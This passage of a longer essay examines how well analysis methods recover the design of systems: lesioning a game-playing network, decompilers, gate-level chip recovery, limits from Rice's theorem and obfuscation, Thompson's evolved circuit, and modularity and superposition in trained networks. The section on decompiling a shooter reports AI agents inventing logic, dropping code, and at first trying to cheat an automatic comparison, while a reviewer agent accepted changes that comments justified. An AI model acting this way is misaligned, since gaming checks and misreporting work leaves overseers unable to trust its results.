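The paper's most lasting proposal is to test research methods on complex artificial systems with a known ground truth before trusting them on a brain. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) calls this a "seminal principle". It adds that researchers in computational neuroscience and AI already test new methods on standard data sets or on artificial data with known properties.

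Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the lesion study on a small neural network that plays Space Invaders. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find its connections and weights. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

When parts were lesioned one at a time, cutting the loop that connects unit 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but deleting the whole unit, including the loop, did no harm. Unit 0 is the output for doing nothing. An input numbered −4 excites it, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, the unit becomes so active that the player mostly stands still and gets shot. If the experimenter also cuts the connection from −4, the unit's activity stays low and the network plays as well as before. Neurologists know of similar cases,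 in which a second injury partly or completely reverses the effect of an earlier one.

To detect such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, the average difference it makes when added to the others. The method is easiest to follow with only the two connections involved here, where normal play scores 1 and standing still scores 0.

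| Connections left intact | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the loop | 1 |
| Only the connection from −4 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

Restoring the loop raises the score by 1 if the connection from −4 is intact and has no effect otherwise, so the loop's value is ½. Restoring the connection from −4 lowers the score by 1 if the loop is missing and has no effect otherwise, so its value is −½. An experimenter who cut only that connection would have seen no effect and ignored it. The loop also had a high value in the full network, and the connection from −4 had a negative one.

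Even so, a Shapley value measures only how much a part contributes, not what it computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag worked out the mechanism by examining the activity around the few connections with extreme values. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional part, so they had to sample them even for this tiny network.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neural networks are a better test than a microprocessor because they have more in common with brains. She recommends using trained networks that nobody understands yet, because investigators who know the answer may steer a method towards it and then credit the method with finding it. The 6502 study shows how this could happen, since its six shared signals were chosen because they were the easiest to interpret. Simple test systems also favour methods that look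 for simple mechanisms.

When the right answer isn't known, Lindsay would judge a method by whether its results suggest a new experiment and whether that experiment turns out as predicted. This requirement is sensible, but it can't fully replace a known answer, because two different descriptions of a network can predict the same result. Researchers have since built networks with known answers by compiling programs into weights.

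Researchers can also use artificial networks of known design to test whether a method picks the right model from several candidates. Neuroscientists often support a model of a brain area by showing that the model's activity resembles recordings from that area. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain recordings with the activity of known artificial networks and checked whether common comparison methods identified the right one. The methods' success varied considerably and depended on factors unrelated to the network's design, such as which images the experimenters used.

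A study of a simulated zebrafish larva had a more encouraging result. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) recorded 36 units in the larva's visual and motor circuits while it watched moving stripes. They used a language model to write and repeatedly improve programs that predict this activity. The best program was much more accurate than standard forecasting methods on the kinds of motion used to develop it, but it failed on a new kind, and the influences between its units did not match those in the simulated fish. When the researchers also specified which units were connected, the search found a program that worked for the new motion. Its connections matched the simulated fish's in which ones excite and which suppress, and their strengths were close to the true values.

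In the same study, when Lueckmann and colleagues left out the signals coming from the eyes, even the true circuit made worse predictions than a simple average of past activity, because the simulated activity died away. Choosing between models by accuracy alone would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one.

Knowing the connections was enough for the fish but not for the chip, mainly because the two studies had different goals. Lueckmann and colleagues wanted to know how strongly the units affect one another, and the simulation's designers had already defined those units by their roles, such as responding to outward motion. Jonas and Kording could already simulate every interaction between transistors and were looking for the modules the transistors form.

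## How much of a design can engineers recover when every part is visible?

Some engineers routinely look for the modules in finished systems. Security analysts do this with malicious programs that arrive without source code, and chip analysts do it with competitors' products or chips that someone may have tampered with. Like the investigators of the 6502, they can inspect every part, but they use different methods and often succeed.

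### What a compiler throws away

This short C function adds up the prices in a shopping basket:

```c
/* Total price of the goods, in pence */
int basket_total(const int *prices, int count) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += prices[i];
    return total;
}
```

A compiler for a 32-bit RISC-V processor might turn the function into ten instructions. By convention, the caller puts the list's address in register x10 and the number of items in x11, and the function returns its result in x10.

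| Line | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mv x15, x10` | Copy x10 to x15 |
| 2 | `li x10, 0` | Set x10 to 0 |
| 3 | `blez x11, line 10` | If x11 is 0 or less, go to line 10 |
| 4 | `slli x11, x11, 2` | Multiply x11 by 4 |
| 5 | `add x11, x11, x15` | Add x15 to x11 |
| 6 | `lw x14, 0(x15)` | Load the number at address x15 into x14 |
| 7 | `addi x15, x15, 4` | Add 4 to x15 |
| 8 | `add x10, x10, x14` | Add x14 to x10 |
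| 9 | `bne x15, x11, line 6` | If x15 and x11 differ, go to line 6 |
| 10 | `ret` | Return to the caller |

The comment, the names and the counter `i` are gone. The compiler replaced the counter with an address that moves through the list until it reaches the end, which takes less work. The `for` loop has become two conditional jumps. The types have partly survived, since line 3 treats the number of items as signed, but nothing shows whether the prices are signed too. A compiler may also remove the function by copying its instructions into every place that uses it, leaving nothing to mark where it began or ended.

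Many other source programs would produce the same ten instructions, including a function called `season_goals` that adds up a footballer's goals. In their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can recover the original source with certainty. They say the practical aim is readable code that does the same thing.

### How a decompiler works

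Decompilation means producing readable source code from machine code. Traditional decompilers such as Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, do this in several stages, using fixed rules.

The first step, disassembly, divides the program's bytes into instructions. This is easy when all instructions are the same length, as in the example. On Intel processors, instructions vary from 1 to 15 bytes, and a disassembler that starts at the wrong byte reads the wrong instructions.

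The decompiler then builds a control-flow graph. It groups instructions that always run one after another into blocks, and draws an arrow wherever the program can go from one block to another. The blocks here are lines 1–3, 4–5, 6–9 and 10. An arrow runs from the end of lines 6–9 back to their start, so those lines form a loop.

Data-flow analysis traces each value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. Register x10 holds the list's address on line 1 and the running total from line 2 onwards, so the decompiler treats it as two variables. Line 6 loads a number into x14 only so that line 8 can add it, so the decompiler merges the load and the addition into one step.

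Type inference determines what kind of value each variable holds. Line 6 uses x15 as an address, and x15 began as a copy of the first argument, so that argument must be an address. Line 7 advances x15 by four bytes each time, which suggests a list of four-byte items.

Finally, structuring replaces the jumps with loops and conditions. The result would look something like this:

```c
int FUN_00010400(int *param_1, int param_2) {
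    int iVar1 = 0;
    if (param_2 > 0) {
        int *piVar2 = param_1 + param_2;
        do {
            iVar1 = iVar1 + *param_1;
            param_1 = param_1 + 1;
        } while (param_1 != piVar2);
    }
    return iVar1;
}
```

Here `*param_1` is the number stored at the address `param_1`, and adding 1 to the address moves it to the next item. The code is correct, and a programmer would soon see that it adds up a list. It contains nothing about prices, but other parts of the program might, for example by printing the result after a pound sign.

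### Code that works and code that explains

Language models can use such clues to suggest names, and they write more natural code than rule-based decompilers, but they can also change what the code does without anyone noticing. Kohli and colleagues tested eight language-model methods on 500 C functions. They compiled the functions for nine kinds of processor at five levels of optimisation, with and without the function names that compilers sometimes leave in.

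The most accurate method, Agent4Decompile, gives a language model the output of an ordinary decompiler and has it repair errors found by compiling and testing the code. The recovered function ran and gave the right answers on the test inputs in 58% of cases, and recompiling it reproduced the original machine code exactly in 22%. But the code was hardly more readable than the decompiler's. FidelityGPT scored much better for readability but gave the right answers in only 35% of cases. Kohli and colleagues ran both methods with an openly available model of 31 billion weights, so larger models would probably do better.

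*SK2Decompile* (2025) uses a separate model for each of the two goals. One recovers the program's structure, which the paper calls the skeleton, and the other adds the names, or skin. On two sets of short programming exercises, about 70% and 60% of the recovered programs worked. In the test by Kohli and colleagues, only 33% did, probably because the functions were harder and many were compiled for processors the models had not been trained on.

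*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI agents could learn about whole programs from their machine code. Experts wrote 19 programs from scratch so that none would be in a model's training data. The programs averaged about 17,000 lines each. The agents had to understand each program well enough to complete a task, such as operating a secret network protocol or triggering hidden features in a game.

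With a limited budget, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. Without a spending limit or safeguards, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts. Popular AI (2026) reports OpenAI's single-attempt figures in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* as 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Spence and colleagues note that it is still hard to tell which of several attempts is right.

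Removing leftover names had a large effect on the agents, while compiler optimisation, a classic obstacle for human analysts, made little difference. Spence and colleagues think this suggests that agents rely more on words than on reasoning about instructions. An early version of one program still contained the internal name of a hidden feature as readable text. An agent searched for text, found the name and triggered the feature without analysing the code.

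### Matching old games byte for byte

Fans of old video games hold their decompilations to a stricter standard, called matching decompilation. They write C code that produces exactly the same bytes as the published game when built with the original compiler and settings. According to gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, fans have done this for Super Mario 64 and The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time.

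Decompiling a video game used to take volunteers years. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that the people running decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects, decided to close it in October 2026 because AI had made the work so easy that the community around it had broken down. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that matching decompilation suits AI agents because they can check their own work for hours without a person grading it. It adds that many recently finished projects built on five or six years of volunteer work.

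A project without such a check shows why one matters. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (*Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*). In a month, the agents covered about 80% of the game. The decompiled game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was very readable.

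It was also wrong, because the agents had invented some logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. Another agent was supposed to review their work, but it accepted many of the changes because comments in the code justified them. Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original. The agents at first tried to cheat it, according to Tom's Hardware, but 99% of the game's functions are now present and 83% match byte for byte.

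A match guarantees that the recovered function behaves like the original on every input, which no set of tests can do. It is also evidence of how the programmer wrote the function, because small changes to source code often make a compiler choose different registers or reorder instructions. But it isn't evidence of the original names or comments, since code that uses the name `season_goals` would match perfectly even if the original was written for a shopping basket.

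### From gates back to modules

Chip designers usually write register-transfer code, which specifies what each register will hold after the next clock tick. Design software turns this code into a netlist of gates and wires, losing the names and most of the boundaries between modules. A survey of hardware reverse engineering, also titled *SoK* (2026), divides recovering the design into four steps: splitting the netlist into regions, identifying modules, recovering algorithms and making sense of the whole.

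Suppose a 32-bit adder is somewhere among 100,000 unlabelled gates. An analysis program can look for small groups of connected gates with three inputs and two outputs, and try all eight input combinations on each. If the outputs are always the right sum and carry, the group is a full adder, whichever gates the designer built it from. The program then checks whether the carry output of one full adder leads to the carry input of another. A chain of 32 is a 32-bit adder, and the order of the chain shows which wires are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on. The program can then follow those wires to the flip-flops, which each store one bit, to find which flip-flops together hold a number.

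*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes this kind of search in a reprogrammable chip from the iPhone 7. Such chips have special gates for carries, so the researchers could find arithmetic circuits by looking for carry gates in a row. They also worked inwards from the chip's external connections, which follow published standards, and identified 615 gates that belonged to five of them.

Control circuits look different from arithmetic circuits. The flip-flops that store the bits of a number usually have nearly identical gates in front of them, because the chip handles every bit the same way. According to the hardware survey, analysts therefore treat flip-flops with unusual gates in front of them as probable parts of a state machine, which controls what the chip does next.

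The box with one lamp and two buttons, which L* needed a teacher to learn, would be easy to recover from its netlist. It could contain two flip-flops, p and q. Pressing a flips p, pressing b flips q, and the lamp lights when both are 0. A program can list every state and transition by trying both buttons for each of the four combinations of p and q. The netlist also limits the number of possible states, which Moore's experimenter had no way to do, because a machine with k flip-flops has at most 2ᵏ states. For a whole chip this limit is too large to be useful, so analysts first have to isolate the few flip-flops that belong to the state machine.

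Engineers often look for state machines by searching for loops in the circuit, because a state machine's next state depends on its current one. In the iPhone chip, this didn't narrow the search much, because more than 5,000 gates all fed back into one another.

### The ISCAS-85 circuits

In 1985, researchers at ISCAS, a circuits conference, distributed ten circuits as lists of gates for comparing chip-testing programs. The circuits became standard benchmarks, but the release did not include their high-level designs. Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes recovered those designs and published the results in 1999. In their abstract, reproduced on *ISCAS High-Level Models*, they remark that digital designers rarely need to work from gates back to a high-level design.

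The engineers worked largely by hand. They looked for common design components and repeated groups of gates, and worked out truth tables for small groups they did not recognise. They found that the circuits included arithmetic units, error correctors and a controller that decides which of 27 requests to serve first.

One circuit, c6288, has about 2,400 gates, most of them in 240 similar adder cells arranged in 15 rows of 16. One would expect this layout in a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Long multiplication in binary adds 16 shifted copies of one number, with a copy replaced by 0 wherever the other number has a 0, and adding 16 numbers takes 15 additions.

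Two other circuits, c499 and c1355, correct errors in 32-bit data and have the same function. c1355 replaces each XOR gate in c499 with four NAND gates, so anyone who recognises that group of four can redraw c1355 as c499.

*ISCAS HLM*, another page about the project, explains that the recovered models are meant to express the structure implicit in the original designs. Most circuits also have a description in logical equations. An engineer can check by computer whether a model gives the same outputs as the original gates. Matching outputs do not prove that the designers thought of the circuit in the same way, though a grid of 240 adder cells is hard to explain as anything but a multiplier.

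Later researchers automated parts of this work. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) lists programs that find state machines and recover their transition rules, separate control registers from data registers, and identify modules by their logical function. Most such programs only label parts of the netlist. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) presents LOCA, a system that aims to produce complete register-transfer code without a human analyst. LOCA gives a language model the gates that feed each group of registers, with all names removed, and the model has to work out what the registers will hold next. The system uses no prepared templates for operations such as addition, but the model's training data presumably includes many adders.

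### Known parts, known conventions

Software and hardware analysts succeed in much the same way, by looking for familiar parts put together by familiar conventions. The decompiler could identify x10 as holding the first argument because compilers follow a published rule. The netlist program could find the adder by searching for a known truth table. Jonas and Kording's methods used no such knowledge of the 6502.

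Old games also contain many familiar parts. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis says that Claude may recognise an audio routine in 2,000 lines that look like noise to a person. Lewis explains in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that most games for the console control its graphics chip through a library that Nintendo supplied. People decompiling a game that doesn't use the library have to work out its graphics code separately.

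Results get worse when the conventions are unfamiliar. Kohli and colleagues had Claude translate 50 C functions into other languages, compiled them, and asked language models to recover the source. With one round of compiler feedback, the models recovered working code for 59% of the original C functions but only 1% of the Rust ones. This was partly because the models described the functions' inputs and outputs incorrectly, so the test program could not call them. When the models could answer in C, they still recovered only 10% of the Rust functions. Decompilers are designed mainly for C, and Rust programs contain extra code, such as checks that stop them from reading past the end of a list.

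Optimisation can also make familiar parts harder to recognise. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes how design software may merge an operation with neighbouring logic. A search for an intact adder could then fail even though the chip adds correctly. A program that looks only for chains of full adders would also miss an adder that works out its carries in advance.

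### What no method can guarantee

Several theorems limit what any method of analysis can do. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the oldest in 1953. It concerns questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever outputs 13. Rice proved that if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for all programs.

No procedure can always tell whether a program will print 13. If one existed, an engineer could use it to tell whether a given program P finishes, by writing a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 13. The new program prints 13 exactly when P finishes, so checking for 13 would settle whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

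Rice's theorem depends on programs having unlimited memory, so it does not apply to finite circuits. A four-bit adder has eight input wires (ignoring the constant carry), and an engineer can answer any question about its outputs by trying all 256 combinations. A 32-bit adder has 64 input wires, and testing every combination at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. But an engineer who knows that the adder is a chain of 32 full adders can prove the whole chain correct with only eight tests on each.

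Not every finite system has such a shortcut. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of networks of ReLUs, the units that replace negative totals with zero, is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every such network would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. One of these problems is to find values of 0 or 1 that satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "a is 1, or b is 1, or c is 0". A network can test this condition by computing

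1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 when the condition fails and 1 otherwise. To rule out fractions between 0 and 1, the network can also compute

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each input x, which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive if x is in between. Let the output be the sum of all the condition tests minus the sum of all these penalties. With m conditions, the output can reach m only if some choice of 0s and 1s satisfies every condition. So even a question as simple as "can the output ever be m?" can be as hard as the original problem, although every weight is visible.

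Finding the mechanism of one behaviour can be equally hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many versions of this task, such as finding the smallest circuit in a network that can produce a given behaviour on its own. They proved that many versions are intractable. Some remain so even when an approximate answer is enough, or when quantities such as the number of layers are small.

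They also found that some less ambitious tasks are easy. For example, one can delete units one at a time until the network's output for a single input changes, then put the last one back. This quickly gives a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it needs. But the circuit may be much larger than necessary, and deleting the units in another order may give a different circuit.

### Hiding a design on purpose

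Programmers sometimes obfuscate code, rewriting it to make it hard to understand. If obfuscation were perfect, having the code would be no more useful than having a sealed box that runs it. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

The argument uses a program much like the combination lock. Given the right code, it outputs a secret message, and otherwise it outputs 0. A second program takes another program as its input, tries the right code on it, and reports whether the secret message comes out. Someone who can run both programs but can't read their text has no way to give one to the other as input. If the code is long enough, they have almost no chance of telling the lock from a dummy that always outputs 0. But someone with the text of the lock can give it to the second program and immediately tell which it is. This works however thoroughly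 the text has been scrambled, because the scrambled program still outputs the secret message when given the right code.

The proof covers specially designed programs and does not rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation. Barak and colleagues proposed one called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell in a reasonable time which one an obfuscated version came from. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first general construction in 2013. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build one that is secure if several well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

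Obfuscation seriously limits engineers' ability to recover algorithms. Suppose an engineer builds two circuits that sort 1,000 numbers, one by insertion sort and one by merge sort, and adds unused gates to the smaller one until they are the same size. If the engineer then obfuscates one, an analyst who can see every gate still has no practical way to tell which algorithm it came from. Cryptographic methods can also hide behaviour in some kinds of neural network from anyone without a secret key.

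Those constructions were far too slow for ordinary software, and the protections in everyday use are much weaker. Spence and colleagues applied 44 of their own protections to their test programs. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, but GPT-6 Astra did almost as well as before, though each point cost about one and a half times as much.

Hardness results like these show that no fast method works for every system, assuming the underlying problems really are hard, but they reveal little about how hard a typical system is to analyse. Most software and chips are much easier to analyse than the worst case because their designers had to understand them, and so built them from modules that people could test and reuse. Nobody has to understand a neural network to train it, so this reason for using separate or familiar parts doesn't apply. Training isn't normally designed to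 hide how the network works, either, so the theorems alone don't establish how hard a trained network will be to understand.

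## Does a system that nobody designed have a higher level to find?

Artificial evolution has produced at least one working circuit that is organized very differently from the layers a designer would build. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved it on a reconfigurable chip, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by writing to the chip's memory. The circuit had to fit in a 10-by-10 corner of the grid and distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 for the other.

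A circuit with a clock could do this easily by timing the input, but Thompson provided no clock. Each cell passes on a signal within five billionths of a second, while a single cycle of the lower tone lasts 200,000 times as long.

The program began with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a complete circuit. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and gave the circuit a higher score the more its average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. To make the other 49, the program combined strings, favouring those with high scores, and flipped a few bits at random. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect.

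Nothing inside the circuit counted toward its score. Designers keep voltages out of the middle range, and they avoid loops or control them with a clock, so that they can reason in 0s and 1s. The evolving circuits didn't have to follow these rules. The final circuit is full of loops, and some of its ancestors produced wavering voltages that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer.

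Thompson fixed as many cell outputs as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 cells that mattered. Some of these had no path of wires to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit work less well. Fixing one cell whose output was not connected to anything severely impaired the circuit.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, though some retellings say it failed completely. Another circuit from the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows.

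### What analysis could explain

*Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999) describes how Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit did its job. They first drew it as an ordinary logic diagram, which was right part of the time. Whenever the input goes high, the gates settle within a few tens of nanoseconds and then stay still, as expected from the diagram.

The circuit correctly identifies the tone within 200 billionths of a second after the input goes low. The right answer depends on how long the input was high, which is 500 millionths of a second for the lower tone and 50 millionths for the higher. So the circuit somehow measures the length of a period during which none of its gates is switching.

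Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. But the chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the period, the internal signals they tapped didn't change, and a detector they built for very brief pulses detected none. The circuit didn't work in simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate chips.

Thompson and Layzell had more success with the later steps. When the input goes low, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate, and its first oscillations differ according to how long the input was high. Two other parts turn this difference into a steady output. The delays on the wires between the parts are critical, and the unconnected cells beside those wires affect the delays. But Thompson and Layzell could not discover how the chip stores how long the input was high. They guessed that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in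 the silicon.

Newell argued that some circuits have no logic level. This circuit has one that covers most of its operation but leaves out the step that measures time, much as a program's instructions leave out the leaking charge behind Rowhammer. The analysis was still useful. Because the circuit returns to the same state each time the input goes high, an engineer can be fairly confident that small errors won't build up over months of use.

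Selection for behaviour can therefore produce a mechanism that crosses the layers a designer would keep separate. One experiment doesn't establish how often this happens, and this one made it more likely by testing circuits on real silicon without a clock. A neural network can't use stray charge in this way, because it runs as software and performs the same arithmetic on any suitable chip, apart from small differences in rounding. If training produces a mechanism that crosses a boundary, that boundary will be between parts of the network's own calculation.

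### Why complex systems might come in modules

Simon (1962) argues in *The Architecture of Complexity* that undesigned systems should usually have modules. He illustrates this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if he stops to answer the phone, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

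Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, which has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs to add only ten in a row, which he manages about 90% of the time, but he has to do it 111 times. On average, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million parts to complete one watch, and Hora about 1,170. That makes Tempus about 2,000 times slower, though Simon's rougher calculation gives 4,000. Simon concludes that among possible complex systems, the ones built from stable units are those that have had time to evolve.

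Simon calls many such systems nearly decomposable, and gives the example of a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but only thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference. The building is nearly decomposable if r_ij is below some small number ε whenever i and j are in different rooms.

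If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, the temperatures within each room will even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms will last for days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change. Each room's temperature is therefore a higher-level variable, and an investigator without the architect's plans could find the rooms from the values of r_ij.

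A search for higher levels needs this kind of structure, but the watchmaker argument gives little reason to expect it in Thompson's circuit or in a neural network, because the argument depends on unfinished work falling apart. Thompson's program copied the best circuit unchanged into every generation, and a training program keeps the weights from one step to the next, so neither has to start again after an interruption. Simon also noted that the hierarchies we notice may be a biased sample, because we might not understand complex systems that lack a hierarchy.

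### Goals that keep changing

Ordinary simulated evolution tends to produce tangled circuits. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that logic circuits evolved towards a fixed goal were highly non-modular. When they switched between related goals every 20 generations, modular circuits evolved, and these adapted quickly after each switch.

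The related goals combined the same subgoals in different ways. For example, one goal might be

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

and the next

(a XOR b) OR (c XOR d).

A circuit with a separate part for each XOR can switch between these goals by changing only how it combines the two results. A circuit that mixes all four inputs from the start may need changes throughout, so it adapts more slowly at every switch. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a model simple enough to solve mathematically, which helps explain why modules appear and why changing goals can speed up evolution.

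Penalising connections can have a similar effect. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment by Jeff Clune and colleagues, who evolved small neural networks to recognise objects on both sides of an eight-pixel retina. Selecting for performance alone produced non-modular networks, even though the task splits into left and right. Modular networks evolved once the researchers also selected for fewer connections.

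Both results suggest that whether a system develops modules depends on the pressures it faces as well as on its task. Training on varied text might act like changing goals, since different passages call for different combinations of the same skills. This is only an analogy, so researchers need to check whether trained networks are modular.

### Looking for modules in trained networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of units with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest of the network. They ignored the signs of the weights and measured each division into groups by its n-cut:

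n-cut = sum over groups of (weight of connections leaving the group ÷ total connection weight of the group's units)

A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated. Suppose the connections between units a and b and between c and d each have weight 5, and the connection between b and c has weight 1. The groups {a, b} and {c, d} each have a weight of 1 leaving them, out of a total of 11, so the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11, or about 0.18. The groups {a, c} and {b, d} have no internal connections, so their n-cut is 2.

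Filan and colleagues usually found lower values after training than before. But any uneven set of weights can form some clusters by chance, so they also compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six large image classifiers were each more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled copies. Of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, only one was more clustered than all its copies, and five were less clustered than every copy.

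Clusters of connections also may not correspond to functions. Researchers can test for functions more directly by disabling units. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six language models, with between 24 billion and 123 billion weights, 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of units mattered most. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these units on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Disrupting one task's units reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

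This is better evidence of specialised parts than the 6502 lesion study, because the damage carried over to related tasks and mostly spared unrelated ones. But a domain such as formal reasoning is very broad, and knowing which units it depends on doesn't reveal the steps of a calculation. The result also may not extend to other kinds of network. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tried to split classifiers into smaller parts that together made the same decisions, even in borderline cases. This largely worked for language models but often failed for image classifiers.

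A failed search can also mean that the investigator looked in the wrong place. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on several simple tasks, such as pointing away from a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They looked for two sets of units, each of which would disrupt only one task if disabled. In one type of network, the best-known way of choosing units scored 0.00 on their measure of separation. The score rose to 0.37 when they first rotated the activations, as in the search for the two-pairs algorithm, and to 0.47 when they allowed other reversible linear transformations, which can also stretch and skew the activations. The network had separable parts, but each was spread across many units.

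### Three features in two units

Sometimes even a rotation cannot give each feature its own unit. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, so single units take part in several features. A small example with constructed weights shows how two units can store three features, A, B and C, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0):

unit 1 = A − 0.5B − 0.5C

unit 2 = 0.87B − 0.87C

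On a graph with one axis for each unit, the features point in three directions, 120 degrees apart. The next layer recovers each feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction:

A: unit 1

B: −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2

C: −0.5 × unit 1 − 0.87 × unit 2

It then replaces negative totals with zero. The table gives the results, with small rounding errors removed.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Totals for A, B, C | Recovered A, B, C |
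|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme fails when two or more features are present and works otherwise. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, it fails in only about 0.7% of cases. A network with one unit for A, one for B and none for C would be wrong 5% of the time. The advantage disappears if each feature is present half the time, because both schemes then fail in half of all cases.

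Superposition therefore suits rare features, and most things a language model might need to represent, such as a particular town or chemical, are absent from most sentences. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn arrangements like this triangle when their features are rare. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) regard superposition as an expected result of training and a central obstacle to assigning functions to particular parts of a network.

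In the example, unit 1 responds to all three features, and a value of −0.5 could mean either B or C. The natural parts are the three directions, and two axes cannot line up with three directions, so no rotation will put each feature in its own unit. An investigator has to look for more directions than there are units, usually without knowing how many directions there are.

But units are sometimes natural parts. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, for small groups of units that were often important together. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Without this group, the model's preferred continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Switching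 off nearly all the other 86,000 units of the same kind in those layers hardly changed the predictions.

Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so removing units one at a time would have missed the group. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups, for tasks such as closing brackets and adding numbers. Groups like these accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of new pieces of text, and they accounted for the contribution of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. The search may have missed simple groups in some of the rest, but others may have none.

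### Would different networks find the same concepts?

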